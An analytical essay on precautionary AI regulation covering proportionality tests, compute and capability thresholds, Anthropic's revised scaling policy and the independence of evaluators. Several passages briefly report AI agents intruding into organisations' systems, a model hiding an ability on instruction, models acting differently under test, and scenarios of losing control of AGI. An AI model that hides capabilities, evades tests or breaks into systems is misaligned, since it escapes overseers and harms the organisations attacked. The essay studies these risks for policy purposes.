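All four genuine false alarms occurred in the United States. The government had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return in force, put a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and was slow to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs. The worst case was the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials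 had received 107 reports, including six deaths, of a rare nerve disease that they suspected the vaccine had caused. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

The share of false alarms, four out of 88 or under 5%, does not measure the share of precautionary rules that are needless. The cases come from critics' lists, most of them from four works, so they are not a sample of such rules. The critics may have chosen badly, and some rules may have done harm that nobody wrote about. The standard of proof also keeps the count low, because unsettled cases do not count as false alarms. If they all turned out to be harmless, the count would rise from four to more than thirty.

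The definition also leaves out some kinds of harm. Fear of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children, but the case did not count because the government never restricted the vaccine. A very expensive rule against a real but trivial danger would not count either. Hansen and Tickner show that most of the critics' chosen examples were poor, but their evidence does not support their broader conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". The report they wrote for also favours precaution, and its chapter *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests, so it would help if someone with no stake in the argument sorted the 88 cases again.

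AI may have had a false alarm too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Hansen and Tickner would not count this case, since no government was involved. The nine-month delay probably did little harm.

### Training a possible AGI

Suppose a company plans a training run that might produce AGI. Under Rio's version, a government could not refuse to act merely because scientists disagreed about the danger. It would have to consider cost-effective measures, such as better security and tests during training, but the run could go ahead. Even this modest requirement goes further than Broughel would. He wants regulators to demonstrate empirically that a problem exists before they regulate, but for a disaster that can happen only once, conclusive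 evidence would come too late.

A reversed burden of proof would stop the training run until the company had shown that it was safe. American drug makers already work under a similar burden, but they can try a new medicine on a few patients and stop if those patients become ill. An AI developer can test smaller models, but a dangerous ability might appear only in the large one, so the developer might have to take the risk of training it to find out whether it is safe. The rule would amount to a ban if the regulator demanded near certainty, but would work more like a licence if the regulator accepted strong but incomplete evidence.

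AGI only partly meets Gardiner's conditions. Nobody has reliable probabilities for what it would do, and almost everyone would find a permanent loss of human control unacceptable. It has become harder to call such a loss unrealistic since AI agents began breaking into real organisations' systems in 2026. But Gardiner also requires that people care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and a patient with an incurable disease might care very much about what AGI could achieve beyond today's AI. This condition holds only if safer systems could provide most of the same benefits.

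The maximin choice also depends on who is choosing. If governments could jointly stop all such training, the worst result of stopping might be slower progress. But if one company stops alone, the worst result is that a rival trains the system anyway and loses control of it, which is as bad as the worst result of going ahead. Gardiner's rule therefore gives the company no reason to wait.

### The case for prohibition

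*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should prevent AGI from being built until people know how to do it safely. It defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI. His main argument is that people could lose control of AGI. Developers train these systems without specifying how they should reach their goals, and cannot tell what a system has learned by examining the billions of numbers inside it. If a system were also far faster than people and able to improve itself, people would be unable to control it and might never regain control.

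Even a system that did what its owners wanted could give a few companies enormous power, or lead a rival state to start a war to stop it. Aguirre also thinks people would lose little by waiting, because "tool AI", which would lack at least one of the three properties, could still speed up science and improve medicine. He proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems and legal caps on the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI. Governments could enforce the caps through the few firms that make the chips.

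This argument comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions, because Aguirre describes an unacceptable outcome and a safer way to get most of the benefits. The most disputed premise is that control is impossible, which would make a catastrophe very likely. The incidents of 2026 suggest that companies can lose track of their agents, but the companies could still shut them down. People also manage employees whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, although an AGI might think hundreds of times faster than its managers, which no employee does. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the case for prohibition would depend much more on how well tool AI could replace AGI. It would also be difficult to draw the line between the two, since the agents that companies already sell combine considerable autonomy and generality.

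### The case against strong precaution

Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote his paper in 2023, when it was easier to doubt that AGI was possible, but his argument about trade-offs does not depend on that doubt. Strict rules could delay medical treatments and economic growth, and a richer society can cope better with many kinds of danger. Licences could also protect large companies from smaller competitors and from open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

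He compares prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and on adapting as problems appear. In his table of eight scenarios, resilience is better in four and either might be better in the rest, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But the four scenarios that favour resilience are those where AGI is impossible, where it is harmless, or where prevention cannot work, so the result follows from how he set up the table. Counting scenarios also ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. Because nobody can adapt after extinction, prevention seems clearly better where the risk is existential and prevention is cheap.

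Ahteensuu (2007) distinguishes the claim that the precautionary principle is flawed in itself from the claim that it should not govern a particular decision. Broughel makes the first claim when he calls the principle incoherent, but he later accepts strict oversight for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as those from software likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. That is a precautionary rule with a high standard of evidence, so his main disagreement with Aguirre is about whether AGI meets that standard and whether people would have time to correct a mistake. Broughel presumes that early signs would precede an AI catastrophe. The 2026 incidents may be such signs, but they help only if someone acts on them.

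Waiting could do great harm. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 1,300 times as many. On these invented figures, a year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. A ban might also last longer than anyone intended. After American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, they approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s.

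This calculation assumes that everyone waits. If one company stopped and its rivals carried on, the medical benefits would arrive almost as soon, and the catastrophe might too. Broughel fears that a pause would make things worse, because careful developers would stop while North Korea or terrorists continued. Terrorists are unlikely to obtain the huge number of chips that frontier training needs, though they might steal a finished model. A less careful company or a Chinese project is more likely to benefit. But a pause by the leading developer might reduce the pressure on others to hurry, or persuade a government to impose the same limit on everyone. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short and too partial to show how rivals would respond to a long one.

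## Making precaution proportionate to the risk

Two governments could agree that a planned training run is dangerous and still disagree about whether to demand better security, a short pause or a ban. Most versions of the precautionary principle justify acting before the evidence is complete, but do not specify how strong the action should be. "Precautionary proportionality" combines the older principles of precaution and proportionality, and has no settled definition.

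### Tests of proportionality

Proportionality comes from nineteenth-century Prussian law on police powers, and European courts now apply it to most kinds of government action. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work just as well. A court can also reject a measure as excessive if its burdens far outweigh its benefits, even if nothing milder would work.

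A case about animal feed shows how courts combine this test with precaution. In December 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to livestock to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people, but nobody had proved it, and an EU scientific committee saw no immediate risk. Pfizer, the drug's only manufacturer, sued. In 2002 the court upheld the ban. It ruled that the EU could act without waiting for proof if the risk was more than hypothetical, and that the ban was not "manifestly inappropriate". Judges who apply such a lenient standard will rarely overrule a cautious regulator, so the people who write AI rules would be mostly responsible for keeping them proportionate.

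In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission advised that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with similar measures, and non-discriminatory. It said officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as the science develops, and make clear who has to produce the missing evidence. The Commission added that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

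Nobody can judge whether a measure is necessary until someone has set the "chosen level of protection" by deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the government will accept 0.2%. A pause that halves the risk isn't enough, because it leaves 0.5%. A moratorium that cuts the risk by 90% leaves 0.1%, so it is necessary unless a less restrictive measure would also bring the risk down to 0.2%. If the government accepted 0.5%, the moratorium would be unnecessary because the pause would be enough.

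Daniel Steel argues that a proportionate precaution must pass his consistency test and be efficient, meaning it has the least harmful side effects of all the precautions that pass. The efficiency requirement works well when two precautions protect people equally well. It is less helpful when one gives partial protection with mild side effects and the other gives nearly complete protection with severe ones, which is the usual choice with AI.

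In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book about animals and other beings that may be able to suffer, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a test for cases where people disagree about values as well as facts. A panel of ordinary citizens would ask whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle given the values they share, would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, avoids doing more than is reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how they treat similar risks. A panel could ask the same questions about a training run, and its answers would have more public authority than a company's. But members might never agree on an acceptable level of risk, and people in other countries would have no seat on the panel.

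### A pause and a moratorium

Suppose experts put the chance that an AI project will cause a catastrophe anywhere between 0.1% and 5%. The government can do nothing, impose a pause that costs 2 units and halves the risk, or impose a moratorium that costs 100 units and cuts it by 90%. A unit could be a billion dollars or any other measure of value, and the numbers are illustrative.

If the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and its probability is *p*, the pause prevents an expected harm of 0.5 × *p* × 1,000, or 500*p*. The pause causes a loss of 2 units, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.4%. The moratorium prevents 900*p* but causes a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 11%. That is more than twice the highest estimate, so the moratorium is not worthwhile under any of the estimates.

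If the catastrophe would instead do 100,000 units of harm, the pause prevents 50,000*p* units, which is 50 even at the lowest estimate. The moratorium prevents 90,000*p*. That is 40,000*p* more than the pause, but it also costs 98 units more, so the moratorium is the better choice if *p* is above about 0.25%.

Each figure in the table is the cost of a measure plus the expected harm that remains, so the lowest figure in each row is the best choice.

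| Harm | Probability | Do nothing | Pause | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 100.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 7 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 27 | 105 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 52 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 502 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 2,502 | 600 |

A proportionate measure can therefore be a strict one. The moratorium costs the same in every row, but it is excessive when the harm is small and proportionate when the harm is large and fairly likely. In the bottom row, a government that chose the pause because it seemed moderate would make an expensive mistake.

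The example also helps show which disagreements matter. If the harm is 100,000 units, the pause is better than doing nothing at every probability in the range, so the government can impose it without deciding which expert is right. It can then use the pause to find out whether the probability is above 0.25%.

Putting a number on the harm is the hardest step. At a probability of 1%, the moratorium is better than the pause only if the harm is above 24,500 units. Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad would choose the moratorium however unlikely the catastrophe was. The percentages are uncertain too. If a national moratorium mostly moved the work abroad, it might remove 10% of the risk instead of 90%. A pause that other countries joined could then do much more good than a moratorium they ignored.

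### Computing power as a trigger

Legislators can't repeat this calculation for every model, so they write triggers, which are stated findings or thresholds that bring a duty into force. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model does not carry such risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that does. The California and New York laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. A model between the two thresholds brings its developer extra duties in the EU but falls outside both state laws.

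The main advantage of this trigger is that a regulator can estimate the figure before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, whereas tests of what the model can do are possible only once the model exists.

Computing power is becoming a worse measure of an AI model's ability. In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about 27 months later.

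Training methods have also changed since lawmakers settled on these figures in 2023. At that time, developers used most of a model's computing power for pre-training, when it learns from a huge collection of text. Since then they have made large gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers. Both the EU and California count this later training. But neither counts the computing power that customers use to run the finished model, even though recent models do much better with more time to work on a problem. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break into a partly protected browser, so a tester who stopped it after an hour would have recorded a failure.

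Distillation is another problem, because a small model trained on a large model's answers may learn, with far less computing, much of what the large one can do. The AI Act's preamble counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, but a developer who collected answers from another company's model might not know how much computing that company had used.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use the computing power used to train models as a first filter for picking out those that deserve a closer look. This seems right, because training compute is a good enough measure for deciding who must notify a regulator and run tests, but too crude for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

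### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold takes effect when a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Such thresholds are much closer to what regulators care about, but few laws use them. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait for harm.

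Capability is also hard to measure. A model might hide an ability, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to, or testers might not know how to bring the ability out. Anthropic has found that test results can be unclear even without these problems. In Anthropic (2026), its account of a major change to its safety policy, the company reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the results arrive.

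Regulators can partly deal with this by increasing testing in stages. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. A developer could run cheap tests on every model and pay for a laboratory trial only when those tests no longer rule out danger. While waiting for the trial's results, it could apply the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, which is a proportionate response to weak evidence if they cost little.

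Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define a capability. Until February 2026, the company's lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence and without subjective judgements. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

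Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the current definition of the threshold, after further changes in April and July. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At twice that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

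The pace test has a large gap. If AI did most of the research but progress stayed steady because chips were scarce, Anthropic would not consider the test met. The company argues that the test should detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress. But a developer in that position might already have lost much of its ability to check the research its models were doing, and the other test would help only once the models could replace the whole research staff.

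Reporting rules have a similar problem with small incidents. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act which found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses. A developer whose agents made ten minor intrusions might not have to report any of them, although together they could be good evidence of a serious fault.

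### Tiers and expiry dates

Regulators can sort uses of AI into tiers by risk and set stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The EU's AI Act has four tiers. Spam filters face almost no requirements, chatbots must be identified as machines, and systems that screen job applicants will need risk management and human oversight. A few uses, such as social scoring, are illegal. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) recommends tiers for an international regime too, so that the regime would not intrude needlessly on minor uses.

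These tiers suit products with a single purpose, but one general model can both filter spam and screen applicants. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, with a basic tier and a stricter one for systemic risk. California also has two tiers and reserves most of its duties for developers with high revenue. Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford but a poor guide to danger, because a new company with rich investors could train a very dangerous model before selling anything.

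Within a tier, someone still has to decide how much safety is enough. The AI Act tells providers of high-risk systems to remove or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this would require a company to spend millions even on a trivial improvement. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes instead that regulators match the Act's main requirements, such as human oversight, to how severe and uncertain the risk is.

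Not all of the tiers depend on uncertainty about harm. The ban on social scoring, for example, is mostly a judgement about people's rights. In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, Vargas and De Gregorio argue that the EU's digital rules are moving away from the precautionary principle and its traditional focus on scientific evidence. Evidence about danger still matters a great deal for frontier models, because the case for strict duties mostly concerns what the models might do.

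Lawmakers can also add a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless they renew it, or a review clause, which requires someone to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force. In California, a state department must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can change it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself unless Parliament or the member states object.

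A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date whether or not the risk has changed, and lawmakers often don't re-examine the evidence when that date arrives. Congress let the American ban on many assault weapons expire in 2004, and until 2020 it kept extending some of the surveillance powers it had passed after the attacks of September 2001. A sunset clause is dangerous in a rule against irreversible harm, because a deadlocked legislature could end the rule by doing nothing. It is better suited to a hasty ban, where the greater risk is that the ban stays in place through neglect. A moratorium on training could instead end when developers meet stated conditions, such as passing an agreed test of whether people can shut a model down.

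### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have written triggers for themselves too. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

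The promise always had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate.

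The policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop these filters, which it did at a reasonable cost. But the company also revised the policy. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently would lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and they may have been good ones, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

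Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic explained that ambiguous thresholds had made it hard to persuade others of the danger, that government action had been slow, and that one company could not meet the strictest security standards alone. Its main argument was that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

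The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft by the most capable states has moved to the recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, but only for models that cross the threshold for automated research.

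| Situation | Commitment in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| Close race with a careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the most dangerous situation and has the weakest commitment. The other two commitments require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

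A developer is not justified in continuing just because its competitors would. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do 100,000 units of harm. The total risk is about 4.9%. If one of them stops, the risk falls to about 3.9%, which reduces the expected harm by about 960 units, nearly ten times the loss from the moratorium in the earlier example.

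Anthropic's case also depends on the claim that its absence would make the others more dangerous. It argues that a developer that fell behind would lose the ability to do safety research and influence the industry. On these figures, stopping would do no good if it raised each of the other four risks from 1% to about 1.25%. An increase of that size is quite possible, but stopping could also lower those risks, because a company that gave up revenue to pause would send a costly signal that the danger was real. Williams and Freund note that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, which suggests that rivals do follow its example. They worry that some will now follow it in weakening their commitments.

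Critics of the change have focused on trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit evaluator, fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a clear threshold could justify one small step after another and never reach a point where it had to stop.

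Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see some merit in it. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to take very expensive measures or stop work, so it had a motive to conclude that its models had not crossed it. Williams and Freund think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. This is a fair defence of removing the pledge, but the same conflict of interest could have justified keeping the pledge and letting someone else judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

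In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A specific goal with a deadline is better than a vague promise to improve, but this one did not require Anthropic to hold back a model if the company missed it.

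Anthropic can also pause without a pledge. In November 2026 it postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, and its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed legislation with mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

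Anthropic has chosen to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The end of training is much easier to identify than a doubling in the pace of progress, so there is less room to dispute when the rule applies. Two weeks may be too short to find a well-hidden fault, and Anthropic loses that time to any rival that does not wait. A law requiring every American developer to wait would remove the disadvantage against American rivals, but not against developers in China.

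## Keeping evaluators and regulators independent

Anthropic wrote its own danger thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. An outside evaluator or regulator could make that decision instead, but this would achieve little if the outsider depended on Anthropic for money, information or a future job. Regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, rarely requires a bribe, and the people involved may believe they are still protecting the public.

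### Four routes to capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A lenient rule can be worth billions to a few companies while costing each citizen very little, so the companies lobby much harder than citizens do.

Money is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. An evaluator that relies on fees from developers may hesitate to upset them, and if it has only five large customers, losing one could cost it a fifth of its income. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on developers to some extent, because a small charity would struggle to buy the computing power that frontier tests need.

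The effect of staff moving between overseers and the companies they oversee is harder to judge. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts at credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private practice had generally been tougher in court, perhaps because winning cases advertised their skill. In AI, most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or could earn far more at one, and some own shares in a developer.

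A regulator can also depend on a company for information. Developers hold the models, the computers to test them on and the records of what their agents did. A June 2026 draft of California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits, with two seats for AI businesses, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law dropped the commission but still requires the state to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Engineers from rival firms may expose each other's excuses, but they are less likely to do so when all their employers want the same thing, such as cheaper audits.

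The last route is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials may adopt an industry's views because they admire its people and mix with them. Many AI evaluators studied with the developers' staff and go to the same conferences. An official who thinks that delay mainly helps China will approve models quickly without being lobbied. Cultural capture is hard to prove, since the shared view might be correct.

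A remedy for one kind of dependence may do nothing for another. For example, banning a regulator's staff from taking industry jobs doesn't give it the computers it needs to run tests, and a bigger budget won't change what its staff believe.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative on 473 factories over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

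The researchers chose about half the factories at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random instead of letting factories choose. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

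Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories' average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved.

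Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported much more honestly on the factories in the new one, so choosing more honest auditors cannot explain the results. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual market price, and a badly paid auditor may not be able to afford proper measurements.

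### What would carry over to AI

A central pool to pay evaluators would be fairly easy to set up. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its new AI law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and a similar levy could fund the pool.

Back-checks would work for tests that someone else can repeat. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tests on a model and reports 40 false results. If another team repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, it has about a 99% chance of repeating at least one of the 40. But if only one result is false, and it concerns biological weapons, the chance of repeating that test is 10%. The checking team should therefore always repeat the most important tests and choose the rest at random.

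Random assignment is less useful when there are few evaluators. If only three organisations could test a model for a certain danger, each could expect to be assigned the same developer about once every three years, so it would have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Random assignment would still stop a developer from always hiring the friendliest evaluator.

AI safety testing differs from pollution auditing most in measurement. Two engineers with working instruments at the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law limits how much dust is allowed. Most AI safety tests have no agreed pass mark, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so two honest teams could make the same mistake. Removing auditors' motive to lie, as the Gujarat reforms did, would not help with a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

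The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could order them to close or have their water and electricity cut off. In the United States, no authority can block a model's release because an evaluator found a problem. Honest reports might still influence customers, insurers and courts, but they would probably affect developers less than they affected the factories.

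### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The FAA has had a fine safety record over many decades, but it is also the best-known example of a regulator that delegated too much to a company it was supposed to oversee.

The FAA cannot check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking for it. From 2009 Boeing chose and managed these employees. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 40 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure.

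For the MAX, the FAA at first delegated to Boeing 28 of 87 certification plans, which set out how the company would show that each part of the design met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The delegated work came to include the safety assessment of MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Late in the design, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser on the tail at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also stopped requiring a high G-force reading as a second trigger condition, so a single faulty sensor could activate the software. Key FAA engineers didn't know about these changes.

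Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that at least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Boeing had a strong motive to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed a simulator course.

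Congress changed the system in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. The FAA must also review novel safety-critical features before delegating work on them, and managers may not interfere with the employees who do that work. In 2019, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it began letting the company issue some of them again.

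Boeing's checkers worked for the company, so they were in a weaker position than Gujarat's auditors. The more basic problem was that the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what to worry about. The FAA could have taken back the work on MCAS at any time, but it had little reason to while it believed the software had only limited control over the plane. An AI regulator that delegated testing would face the same problem if a model became much more capable late in training and only the developer knew. A duty to report such changes at once, with personal penalties for hiding them, would help more than another annual audit.

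### Licensed private verifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes a system in which private bodies do most of the regulating and a government commission regulates those bodies. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored SB 813.

A legislature would create the commission, which would license several private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer could join any of them, or none. Each body would audit its members once a year. In return, members would be immune from victims' lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing the members' models. A member would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its body expelled it for breaking the rules.

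The protection would not cover what a developer did with its own models. If Ball's system had existed in July 2026, Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI, because the agents that attacked it were taking part in OpenAI's own test. But if a criminal had used a certified model for the same attack, Hugging Face could normally have sued only the criminal.

Ball recognises that the private bodies would need to recruit from the companies they audit. He suggests making staff sell their shares in developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the bodies' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would help limit financial ties and the movement of staff between developers and the bodies, but would do less to prevent the two from sharing an outlook. A strict cap could also leave a body without enough people who understand the models.

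### New laws in California and Illinois

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that adopt parts of this idea. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. An organisation may charge the developer a market rate, but its fee may not depend on the result. The state can suspend or end its designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. No developer has to hire one, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

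AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors, those who check the controls that companies need to comply with state law. From January 2029, they must register before selling such audits in California. Auditors may not assess systems they helped build, and a firm can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The latest text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also forbids auditors from seeking a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor can hope for an offer throughout the audit and accept it the following week, so the change leaves open a well-known route to capture.

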